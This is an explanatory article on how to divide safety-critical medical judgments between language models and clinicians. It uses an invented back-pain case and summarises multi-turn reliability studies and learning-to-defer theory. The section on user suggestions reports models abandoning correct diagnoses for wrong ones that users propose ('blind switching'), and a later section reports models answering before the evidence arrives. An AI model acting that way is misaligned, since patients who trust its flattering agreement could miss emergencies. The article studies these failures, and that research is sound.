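# Allocating safety-critical judgments between AI and humans when AI reliability varies with context

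## Ways to divide a judgment between a model and a clinician

Human–AI task allocation concerns which judgments a model should make, which a person should make, and how the two should share the rest. The question arises wherever people act on a model's output, and medicine is a good place to study it because a wrong judgment can injure someone and a later scan or operation often shows which judgment was right. Testing the model and the clinicians on the same cases and giving the work to whichever scores higher is sound if that side is better everywhere, but not when the model's reliability varies with context, meaning the kind of case, the place where people use the model, and how long the conversation has run.

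In this invented example, a 44-year-old woman describes her symptoms to a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, which here is the whole conversation so far. A turn is one message from her and the model's reply. At turn 1 she reports an ache in her lower back that began two days ago when she lifted a box. At turn 3 she adds that the pain is now severe and shoots down her left leg. At turn 5 she mentions constipation and attributes it to the codeine she has been taking. At turn 7 she reports tingling in both legs. At turn 9 she mentions in passing that she feels numb when she wipes herself and can't tell whether her bladder is full.

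At turn 1 the right advice is routine, because back pain usually improves within a few weeks, according to *Back pain*, a page for patients from Britain's National Health Service. The same page tells people with back pain to call 999 or go to an emergency department if they have tingling in both legs, lose feeling around the genitals or anus, or notice changes in the bladder or bowels. By turn 9 she has all of these symptoms, which suggest cauda equina syndrome. In this condition something, most often a slipped disc, compresses the nerve roots at the base of the spine. Metcalfe, Hoeritzauer and colleagues explain in *Diagnosis of Cauda Equina Syndrome in the Emergency Department* that late diagnosis can leave a patient with paralysed legs or without bladder control.

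Turn 5 is harder. NICE, Britain's guideline body, tells clinicians to refer adults immediately if they have severe low back pain running into the leg and a new disturbance of bowel function. It restated this rule in a reply published by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator. Read literally, the rule already covers her. But Metcalfe and colleagues point out that altered bowel habit is common among people who take opioids such as codeine, so a careful judge might want to know more before sending her to hospital. Who should judge the urgency at turn 5, and should the same judge still be in charge at turn 9?

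### Five divisions of the work

The model can decide alone. It tells the patient at turn 1 to keep moving and at turn 7 to go to hospital, and no clinician sees either message. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of registered trials, describes this kind of arrangement as one in which the output triggers a clinical action without mandatory human review. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, sorts uses of AI by traffic-light colour. It puts unsupervised triage (sorting patients by urgency) in the red zone, among the uses to avoid without formal evidence and governance.

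The model can also sort cases, answering the plain muscle strains itself and sending the rest to a clinician. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports that the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and a co-author propose a similar approach called case allocation, in which AI manages some cases, a radiologist manages others, and both handle the remainder together. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes AI-led triage that determines how many humans, if any, read an examination. The weakness of sorting is that no clinician learns of this patient if the model classifies her case as a strain at turn 5.

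Under an advisory arrangement, a clinician decides every case and the model supplies an opinion. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) separates arrangements in which the human sees the AI's output before deciding from those in which the human forms a view first and then consults the AI. Both are called "human in the loop", so a hospital cannot tell from the phrase alone whether its clinicians ever assess a case before seeing the model's opinion. A nurse who reads the model's "probable muscle strain" before the patient's own words is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong.

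The separate scores of a clinician and an AI also aren't enough to predict how well the clinician will do with the AI's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows for advice to either improve or degrade human decisions. In the paper's model, when the human and the AI have largely overlapping information, giving the human advice is never the best arrangement; the best arrangement switches directly from the human deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

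A fourth possibility is that the model acts and a human reviews, which Woolley and colleagues list as "human on the loop". The model's reply reaches the patient at once, and a clinician either reads the transcript later or watches several conversations and can step in. How much this protects her depends on how soon the clinician reviews the reply. According to Metcalfe and colleagues, nerve roots may be threatened in as little as six hours, so a review the next morning could catch the model's mistake too late to help her.

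Finally, the human can decide alone, with a nurse taking the history from the first message and no model involved. This is not automatically the safe choice. Metcalfe and colleagues judge that clinicians are also poor at identifying cauda equina syndrome clinically, and that no single symptom or examination finding can rule it out.

A service can change how it divides the judgment during a conversation. It might let the model answer alone while the account suggests a simple strain, require a clinician's decision once a possible warning sign appears, and remove the model entirely at turn 7.

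### Deferral, handover, waiting, abstention and reset

Deferral means passing a decision from the model to a human. At turn 5, for example, the model might ask a nurse whether constipation on codeine with pain down the leg needs an examination today, then relay the answer and continue the conversation. A handover is a deferral after which the human conducts the rest of the conversation. The message about numbness at turn 9 would therefore go to the nurse after a handover, but to the model after a single deferral.

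Hospitals already use "handover" in a stricter sense. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Principles for handover* (2019) quotes a definition of clinical handover as the "transfer of professional responsibility and accountability" for a patient's care to another person or professional group. Software can stop a conversation without transferring responsibility. NHFT, an English NHS trust, runs an online back-pain checker. When a user reports certain warning signs, the checker stops, mentions cauda equina syndrome and tells the user to contact NHS 111, the telephone advice line, immediately. The checker defers by a fixed rule, but no clinician takes responsibility for the patient unless she calls.

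Waiting means withholding a judgment until more evidence arrives, without changing who decides. At turn 3, the model might ask whether the pain affects one leg or both before it offers a view. That delay does very little harm then but could do considerable harm at turn 7, since Metcalfe and colleagues doubt that any period of delay is truly safe once the nerves are under pressure.

Abstention means declining to choose any of the answers on offer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit option to abstain to medical multiple-choice questions. Abstention suits exam questions because nothing further has to happen, but in a consultation somebody has to do something next, and abstention doesn't specify what. If a patient reports a numb patch and the model picks none of "emergency", "see a doctor this week" and "care for yourself at home", the patient still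 doesn't know what to do.

A reset restarts the model on a clean summary of the case instead of the full transcript. By turn 8 the transcript contains several of the model's own replies about muscle strain, and the model's next reply is based on a text that includes them. A clean summary would list the symptoms and omit the earlier guesses. A reset is a repair because the model still makes the judgment, and no human needs to be involved. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) distinguishes telling a model to ignore earlier messages, which leaves them in its context, from deleting or summarising them, which changes the text the model works from. Shnaidman calls both resets, but only the second is a reset in the sense defined above.

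Working systems rework earlier messages in different ways. Anthropic's developer page *Compaction* describes automatically summarising older messages as a conversation nears the model's length limit. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes ERGO, a method that rewrites the user's earlier turns when the model's output entropy jumps. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. A careless summary can also do harm. For example, "Back strain, taking codeine" keeps the guess of back strain but omits the constipation.

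Researchers use "defer", "wait" and "abstain" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, study a model that listens to a clinician-led conversation and at each step outputs either a diagnosis or the word DEFER. DEFER here means that the model waits for more evidence before diagnosing, while the clinician continues the conversation as before. For Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, DEFER transfers the case to a clinician, and a separate action, ASK, obtains one more item of evidence, after which the model must either diagnose or defer. They object that the older choice between deciding and abstaining does not distinguish patients who need another question from those who need a doctor. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) calls its action "wait", whereas *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, uses "abstain" for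 holding off until the evidence suffices. A "deferral rate" from Ge and colleagues therefore measures different behaviour from one reported by Yang and Wu.

### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Any judge can make two kinds of error. A false negative is failing to refer a patient who has the condition, and a false positive is referring a patient who does not. According to Metcalfe and colleagues, about 1 in 300 emergency-department patients with low back pain has cauda equina syndrome, so 3,000 such patients would include about ten with the condition. The table gives invented results for one judge, human or machine.

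| | Has the syndrome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred as an emergency | 9 true positives | 299 false positives | 308 |
| Not referred | 1 false negative | 2,691 true negatives | 2,692 |
| Total | 10 | 2,990 | 3,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the judge refers, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the judge does not refer, here 2,691 of 2,990, also 90%. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct, here 2,700 of 3,000, or 90% again. A judge who never refers anybody would be right about 2,990 of the 3,000 patients, an accuracy of 99.7%, but would miss all 10 emergencies.

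Both measures need an independent standard of truth, which *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls the gold standard. For this condition, it is a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, read together with the symptoms. People whom a chatbot sends home usually get no scan, so its false negatives go undetected unless someone follows up with those people.

In *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, undertriage means underestimating a patient's urgency and overtriage means giving a patient more care than the case needs. Undertriage at turn 9 could leave this patient unable to use her legs, but overtriage can also cause harm. England has around 8,000 suspected cases of cauda equina syndrome a year, according to GIRFT, a national programme for improving NHS care, while Metcalfe and colleagues put confirmed cases below 2,000 for the whole United Kingdom. According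 to *Improving the suspected cauda equina syndrome pathway*, the national pathway requires an emergency scan within four hours of the request, so each needless referral can take up a slot that another patient may need. The scan can also reveal harmless disc bulges that leave a patient afraid to move.

An accuracy score does not account for how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the hypothetical judge in the table is joined by a second, who misses three of the ten patients and needlessly refers only 60 people. The second judge is far more accurate, at 97.9%. The first misses two fewer patients but makes 239 more needless referrals, so the first is preferable if one missed case is worse than about 120 needless referrals. Many people would say it is, because a missed case can mean permanent paralysis and a needless referral mostly means a wasted evening.

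Developers sometimes state in advance how much error they will accept. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* sets three ceilings before any analysis: under 5% for undertriage of urgent cases, under 15% for undertriage of non-urgent cases and under 30% for overtriage. The paper describes zero undertriage of urgent cases as unrealistic when nobody can examine the patient.

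### Why average accuracy does not settle the allocation

Even a score that weighs errors properly is an average over many patients, so it can't settle who would better judge a particular one. A model might do very well with textbook descriptions but badly when a patient mentions the vital symptom only in passing, while an experienced nurse notices the passing mention but grows less attentive after many routine muscle strains. Giving every case to whichever has the better average wastes the other's strengths. The formal deferral rule therefore compares the expected harm from each one's errors on the case at hand.

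Sites differ as well. Among patients whom doctors have already sent for a scan on suspicion of the syndrome, Metcalfe and colleagues report that between 5% and 11% have compressed nerves. If the judge from the table assessed 3,000 patients, one in ten of whom had the condition, with sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, it would refer 270 people correctly and 270 needlessly. Half of the referrals would be correct, compared with about one in 34 before, even though accuracy is 90% in both places. In reality, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because the patients at the second site are harder to tell apart. The consequences of an error also vary by site, since many hospitals cannot readily provide a scan at night. The clinician who would otherwise make the judgment may be a spinal surgeon in one hospital and a junior doctor in another.

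The same difficulty arises within a single case as the conversation progresses. Suppose that a model judges urgency correctly for 95 of 100 patients early in the conversation and for 75 of 100 late in it, while a clinician is correct for 85 at both stages. Both average 85, but using the model early and the clinician late raises the average to 90. At some point between the two stages, the clinician becomes more reliable than the model. These figures are made up, but models do tend to become less reliable as conversations get longer.

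An average over turns also doesn't show which turns a model got wrong. One model could judge this patient's first six turns correctly and the last three wrongly, leaving her at home with her nerves under pressure. Another could judge the first three wrongly, sending her to hospital unnecessarily for a simple strain, and the last six correctly. Both models would be right on two thirds of the turns.

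By turn 9 the model has a longer text to process than at turn 1, but it also has much better evidence, so comparing early and late accuracy can understate how much the added length reduces accuracy. A fair test at turn 9 compares the model with a clinician who has the same nine turns, and it includes the time the clinician needs to read them.

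## How a model's reliability changes during a consultation

In measurements of real models, reliability falls during some conversations and rises during others. A consistent fall would give a service a clear reason to bring in a clinician partway through. Models do worse when a user spreads a problem over several messages than when the user states it all at once. Their answers to patients' follow-up questions also agree with physicians' answers less often than their first replies do, though this agreement stops falling by the third turn. In experiments where each turn brings new facts about the case, accuracy mostly rises. None of the five experiments that bear most directly on whether clinicians overtake models scored clinicians turn by turn, so none can show at what stage, if any, the clinician becomes more reliable than the model.

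A model's score can fall during a conversation for at least four reasons, and the right response depends on which one applies. Later questions may be harder, possibly for the clinician too. The model may be building on its own earlier errors, which gives an advantage to anyone who starts afresh. It may have answered too early, when it should have waited for more evidence. Or it may have accepted a wrong answer that the user proposed, which can happen at any turn.

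### One problem spread over several messages

This line of research began with a non-medical experiment. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks, each written as one complete instruction, and split each instruction into pieces. One task was a school arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long he needs before he is ready, and later messages give the numbers one at a time. Other tasks involved writing Python code, database queries, commands to software tools, table captions or document summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

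The 15 models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On average, they scored 39% lower on the tasks cut into pieces than on the originals, so a score of 90 would become about 55. Rewording explains little of this drop, since models scored 95% of the original level when they received the same pieces in a single bulleted message. The test was also lenient in that each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model could fail at several turns and still receive full marks.

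Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%. The gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The same model, given the same facts, could solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. One good conversation in a test of a medical chatbot is therefore weak evidence about how the next will go.

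A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to comparing early and late turns. The researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and gave the pieces to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in separate messages. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. This evidence would justify treating a conversation differently from a single complete description, but it gives no reason to trust turn 3 more than turn 8.

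Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

Researchers also disagree about what the loss consists of. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants from a series of partial messages. The paper's own method for correcting these misreadings considerably reduced the loss in several models. If this explanation is right, restating the case clearly should help, which is also the idea behind a reset.

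### Follow-up questions from real patients

Laban's simulated users only revealed pieces of a task that was already written in full, whereas real patients ask new questions, often because the last answer worried or confused them. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) collects such exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask medical questions of professionals whose credentials moderators have verified. Each thread contains at least two follow-up questions from the same patient, and every question has a professional's reply. The test used 238 of these threads, with 948 questions.

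Five models received the patient's messages in order and answered each one, with their own earlier answers in the context. GPT-4o graded every answer against the physician's. An answer scored 100 if it matched the physician's explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency. It scored 50 if it had one important gap, such as a missing warning sign. It scored 0 if it addressed the wrong problem, contained an error that could harm the patient or got the urgency dangerously wrong. The table gives the average scores and numbers the turns from one, whereas the paper numbers them from zero.

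| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

Every model scored lower at turn 3 than at turn 1, and completely wrong answers became roughly three times as common. Scores hardly changed after turn 3, but this is less certain than the earlier drop because only 109 of the 238 patients asked a fourth question and only 40 asked a sixth. Patients who kept asking may also differ from those who stopped.

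The two models with the highest initial scores declined the most, but GPT-5's answers at turn 3 scored about as well as GPT-4o's at turn 1. A model can decline a lot and still be the better choice, so the size of the decline is not enough to determine who should make the judgment.

Averages also hide how much a model's accuracy can vary within a single thread. In 28% of Claude Haiku 4.5's threads and 17% of GPT-5's, the model gave at least one fully correct answer and at least one completely wrong one, with nothing in the conversation to show the patient which to believe.

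Wrong answers tended to come in runs. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of about 6. For the other models, the ratio was between 1.9 and 4.2. Munnangi and Savage describe this as a cascade, in which one failure contaminates the answers that follow.

These numbers could also arise without a cascade. Suppose that one thread in five is hard, that the model gets half its answers wrong in hard threads and 2% wrong in the rest, and that an error has no effect on the next answer. The model would still be wrong after 43% of its wrong answers and only 7% of its right ones, because a wrong answer is a sign that the thread is hard. Its overall error rate would be 11.6%, close to GPT-5's 11.3%. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the model's earlier answers but keeps the patient's questions the same.

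### Harder questions or the model's own errors

To test whether a model's own mistakes were lowering its score, Munnangi and Savage repeated the threads with the physician's replies in place of the model's at every earlier turn. If the mistakes were the cause, good earlier answers should restore the score. At turn 3, GPT-5 scored 50.0 with the physician's replies in its context, compared with 59.0 with its own. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also scored between four and five points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3.6 points, a small part of the 25 it had lost, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable change.

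One paper concludes that a model's reliability declines during a consultation more because follow-up questions are intrinsically harder than because the model inherits errors from its earlier replies. The paper replaced those replies with physicians' replies and attributed whatever decline remained to difficulty. GPT-5 lost 16.2 points between turns 1 and 3 with its own replies in the context and 25.2 points with the physicians' replies, so the paper attributes 156% of the decline to difficulty. A share above 100% suggests that replacing the replies did something besides removing errors.

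Length is one possible explanation. The physicians wrote 62 words on average and the models between 227 and 386. The swap removed the model's mistakes, but also most of the text in which the model had listed possible causes and warning signs. Munnangi and Savage suggest that this text had helped the model with its later answers. Alternatively, a context full of short replies may lead a model to write short replies, which are more likely to omit a warning that the grader expects. Comparing the length of the answers in the two runs would help test this.

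Swapping in the physicians' replies also fixed a mismatch. The patients had written their follow-ups to the physician, so in the original run a model might receive "yes, on the left side" in response to a question it had never asked. Fixing this should have raised the scores, but GPT-5's fell further, and that further fall is harder to attribute to the questions alone.

Another possible reason for some of the measured decline is that the grader had less of the relevant information at later turns. GPT-4o saw the patient's current message, the physician's answer and the model's answer, but not the rest of the thread. This leaves nothing out at turn 1, but by turn 3 the patient's message may make little sense alone. A model that gave the emergency warning at turn 2 also loses marks if the physician gives it at turn 3 and the model doesn't repeat it. GPT-4o was itself one of the five models tested,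 and Munnangi and Savage list checking its grades against structured physician ratings as future work.

The control makes it unlikely that GPT-5's own errors explain most of its decline. Harder questions remain a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested this directly yet.

Difficulty also complicates comparisons between short and long conversations. In *MedKGEval*, Yu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight models diagnose simulated patients and found lower scores in longer conversations. But a conversation ended when the model offered a diagnosis or the patient had no more symptoms to report, so harder cases may have lasted longer. Their comparison of single-turn diagnosis with diagnosis in conversation is more informative. The differences were small, with some models scoring higher in conversation and others lower. On a scale from 0 to 1 for English cases, GPT-4o scored 0.49 in a single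 turn and 0.46 in conversation, while Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.48.

### Answering before the evidence arrives

In the example of the woman with back pain, the messages at turns 7 and 9 contain the most important symptoms. A model that reads them properly ought to judge her case better at turn 9 than at turn 1. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models improve in this way. Its benchmark, MINT, cuts 1,035 medical exam cases into pieces and reveals them in order. In one version, the multiple-choice question comes first, with an instruction to wait for enough information before answering. The model may answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the other version, the question comes last.

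On cases from MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the United States licensing exam, GPT-5-mini was right 95.5% of the time when it received the whole case in one message. When the question came first, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time. By the last turn, its accuracy had risen to 94.8%, because it had corrected a wrong first answer in 20.0% of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.7%.

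Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 87.7% at its first answer to 93.2% at the end, compared with 94.1% when it was given the whole case at once. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, because they appear to cover only the cases it answered, and it never answered 21.7% of the MedQA cases when the question came first.

These models were worse early and better later, the opposite of the pattern that would call for a handover. When Fang and colleagues spread the cases over 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns and put the question last, accuracy on MedQA stayed between 93.8% and 96.5%. This shows that a long exchange needn't damage a model's judgment, although the conditions were easy because the model received every fact without having to ask and nobody proposed a wrong diagnosis.

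Fang and colleagues did find one weakness, which is that models commit to an answer too early. More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, despite the instruction to wait. The timing varied widely between models. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average and GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7. Med42-v2-70B, a model trained for medicine, almost always answered before receiving any clinical facts. It also failed to recover fully, finishing at 68.3% on MedQA, compared with 86.3% when given the whole case at once. Laban and colleagues had reported that models that make a mistake during a conversation do not recover. That still seems true of some models, but GPT-5-mini mostly did recover.

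Striking evidence can prompt a model to answer early. Fang and colleagues moved laboratory results to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. It answered at once in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2 and in 13.9% when they came at turn 5. The language of the consultation can also matter. Yu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 offered a diagnosis after an average of 1.1 turns in English and 2.8 in Chinese.

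The harm done by a wrong early answer depends on whether the user continues the conversation. Suppose the model tells the woman at turn 1 that she has strained a muscle. It can correct itself at turn 7 if she keeps writing, but if she closes the chat, she acts on the first answer. The natural remedy for this kind of error is for the model to wait before answering, because a clinician who took over at a late turn would arrive after the harm was done or after the model had corrected itself.

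In a real consultation, though, the clinician has to ask for the facts. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) made models do the same in *MedRoundsQA*. They converted 1,387 exam and journal cases into structured records, and a second model played the patient, answering only from the record. The model under test started with a short note of examination findings, had up to 20 turns to ask questions, and then had to name a diagnosis without being given options.

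All 15 models scored higher with the full record than in the dialogue, by 13 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 63.5% to 24.7%. Kimi-K2.5 was best in dialogue at 41.9%, down from 72.0%. Phi-4 fell least, but it scored only 33.2% with the full record. Mohamed and colleagues compare these losses to a trial in which members of the public did much worse with a chatbot's help than the chatbot did alone.

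Much of the loss probably reflects missing evidence, because the models' questions drew out only 10% to 37% of the facts in the record. This is different from a decline in judgment, since a model that never asks about numbness hasn't become worse at interpreting it. Drawing out more facts didn't guarantee a better result. HuatuoGPT drew out the most and scored 35.9%, while Kimi-K2.5 drew out just 14% and scored higher. Most questions don't separate one diagnosis from another, but asking whether a breathless patient gets worse when lying flat, for instance, helps to identify heart failure.

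When Mohamed and colleagues varied the maximum number of turns, accuracy levelled off after about 6 to 12. The model's questions in the extra turns were relevant but seldom changed the diagnosis. Accuracy didn't fall with more turns, so here too there is no late decline to trigger a handover. A service might still end the model's questioning after about 6 to 12 turns because further questions add little.

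Only some of the errors in this test came from answering too early. Mohamed and colleagues read 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30%, the model never asked the decisive questions. In 40%, it had enough evidence to name the condition but hedged or recommended further tests in general terms. A rule that only tells models to wait longer would not prevent this second kind of failure. Accuracy also differed by 7 to 8 points between patients who spoke like people with the least education and those who spoke like people with the most, although the clinical facts were the same.

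### Suggestions from the user

Patients also suggest their own explanations. The woman with back pain blames her constipation on codeine, and she might go on to ask whether the tingling comes from sitting badly. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, isolated the effect of such suggestions with a "stick-or-switch" test that adds no new clinical facts. The model first chooses between the right diagnosis and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong diagnosis and asks whether to stick with its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong options run out.

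One study compared the share of cases in which a model held its position to the end with the model's accuracy when all the options appeared together. On difficult cases from journals of the American Medical Association, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points, from 78.5% to 76.2%, while GPT-4o lost 16.8 points. Across all 17 models the average loss was 13.5 points, and Qwen 3 32B fell from 60.7% to 12.8%.

The researchers then removed the right diagnosis, so that the correct response was to abstain by choosing "none of the above" and to keep doing so as wrong suggestions arrived. GPT-5.2 did this in 49.0% of the journal cases and 69.5% of the MedQA cases. In about half of the journal cases, then, one of the strongest models of January 2026 accepted a wrong diagnosis at some stage. Guo and colleagues report the 49.0% as a fall of 29.5 points, but their starting point of 78.5% is the model's accuracy when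 the right diagnosis was among the options, not the rate at which it abstained when all the wrong options appeared together. The 29.5 points therefore combine the effect of conversation with the greater difficulty of rejecting every option.

When a model rejects every diagnosis on offer, the system has a reason to pass the case to a clinician. If the model instead adopts the patient's theory, that reason disappears and the conversation continues as though the problem were solved. A service that relies on a model to recognize when no diagnosis fits should test that ability separately, because GPT-5.2's accuracy gave little indication of this weakness.

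Some decline is inevitable under the scoring rule because one lapse ends the sequence, so the share of cases in which the model has held out can only shrink as turns go by. A model that resists each wrong suggestion 90% of the time will resist three in a row only 73% of the time, even if it is no weaker at the third than at the first. This cumulative risk is what matters to the patient, and it grows with the number of wrong suggestions rather than the number of turns. A patient who makes four wrong suggestions in three turns creates a higher risk of a lapse than one who makes none in ten.

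A model shouldn't always keep its first answer, because sometimes the user is right. In another test, the model first abstained correctly, and the next message then offered either the right diagnosis or another wrong one. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the right diagnosis 92.9% of the time and a wrong one 20.1% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 94.4% and 53.0% of the time. Qwen 3 32B accepted both 47.2% of the time, so its change of answer didn't indicate whether the suggested diagnosis was right. Guo and colleagues call this blind switching.

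The messages in the test were mild, offering an alternative diagnosis without arguing for it, and a frightened or insistent patient might press harder. But few patients would go through a list of plausible wrong diagnoses one after another, as the test did. The test shows that suggestions alone can lower a model's reliability, and that the size of the drop varies enormously between models. It is harder to say how often this would happen in a clinic.

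### Clinicians in the same conversations

Whether a human should take over from a model during a consultation depends on how well the human would do at that point, but only Mohamed and colleagues gave clinicians the same test as the models. Three resident physicians, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, questioned the simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. They reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time on average, and the lowest of the three scored 45%. Five models averaged 27%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 32%. The residents also needed fewer turns, about 7 compared with 12 for the models.

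The gap is large, but it may overstate the clinicians' lead over stronger models. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate model in the main dialogue test, was not among the five. Mohamed and colleagues also graded case difficulty by how long four other models reasoned, how often their answers disagreed and how unsure they were. If they used those grades to choose the 60 cases, the selection favoured cases that models find hard. Physicians who rated 90 cases without knowing the grades agreed with 89% of the grades, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

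The scores cover only the final diagnosis, so they don't show when the residents pulled ahead. The residents may have been ahead from their second question, or the models may have kept pace for several turns and then failed to use the information they had received. Only the second possibility would support having the model start the consultation and the clinician finish it.

Munnangi and Savage's threads have scores for every turn, but the physicians' replies are the standard, so the physicians have no scores of their own. A second physician who answered the same follow-up questions without seeing the first one's replies might also agree with the first less often at turn 3 than at turn 1. GPT-5's score fell from 75 at turn 1 to 59 at turn 3. If the second physician's score fell from 80 to 55, GPT-5 would be less reliable than the physician at turn 1 but more reliable at turn 3, and handing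 over to the physician at turn 3 would reduce reliability. If the second physician's score stayed at 70 throughout, the same handover would improve it.

To decide between these cases, researchers would have to score a model and a clinician on the same transcripts at several turns. They would also need current models, because the newest ones in these experiments, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, date from early 2026 or earlier.

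## Choosing between model and clinician for a single case

Even a service that knew how reliable its model and its clinicians were in every case would need a rule for choosing between them. The oldest part of that rule comes from character recognition. In 1957 Chow described a recognition system with one output channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. The design minimised expected loss, given a loss fixed in advance for each outcome.

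Suppose a case has two possible answers, a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and rejecting the case carries a loss of c, which is less than 0.5. If the likelier answer has probability p, giving it carries an expected loss of 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when p is above 1 − c and reject the case otherwise. If c is 0.2, for example, it should answer only when p is above 0.8. A smaller c leads to more rejections and fewer errors, a trade-off that Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analyses.

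*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule does not need exact probabilities. At c = 0.2, for example, the machine answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The harmful errors are those that cross the threshold, such as a stated 0.85 that should be 0.70, and they can become more common when conditions change.

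Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection, so it takes no account of who handles the rejected cases or how well.

### Comparing the model with the person who would decide

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty for passing a case on with the errors of the person who receives it. It gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and therefore passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is right about 70% of these cases and the doctor about 60%. Chow's rule with c set at 0.2 would pass all of them to the doctor, who would give ten more wrong answers per hundred patients than the model would.

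They called their method learning to defer, and proved that it reduces to Chow's kind of rejection when the human's expected loss is the same on every case. Human errors are seldom that uniform. For example, a dermatologist may be excellent on one kind of lesion and poor on another.

Their experiments used real records of criminal defendants and of patients, but the human decision-makers were simulated. In one test, the simulated human had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its answers about younger defendants. This made the human less accurate overall than the model, so anyone choosing between them by average score would have given every case to the model. The best combinations of the two still did better than either alone, because the trained system deferred to the human more often on older defendants, about whom the human was reliable.

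### The optimal rule and the price of a clinician's time

Let p be the probability that the model's most likely answer is right on a particular case, and let q be the probability that the human is right on cases that look the same to the model. The chance of an error is 1 − p if the model decides and 1 − q if the human does, so the system should defer to the human when q is at least as large as p. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule also gives the fewest errors overall when each case stands alone.

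The clinician may have information that the model lacks, as when a nurse on the telephone can hear that a patient is in severe pain. The model never needs to receive this information, because q already includes its average benefit. But it is hard to learn from the model's inputs alone where the information helps.

The choice should also account for the clinician's time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral as the expert's weighted error plus a fixed penalty for using the expert. If an error costs 1 and the penalty is c, the system should defer when q − c is at least p, where q is the clinician's probability of being correct and p is the model's. Setting c at 0.05 means the service would accept one more wrong judgment to spare its clinicians 20 consultations.

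That version still treats all errors as equally bad. To account for their different harms, the system compares the expected harm of each option. The figures in the following example are invented. At turn 5, the model estimates a 5% probability that the woman with back pain has cauda equina syndrome. Among patients whose messages look like hers, a nurse refers 90% of those with the syndrome and 20% of those without it. A needless referral counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed case as 100 and the nurse's time as 0.1.

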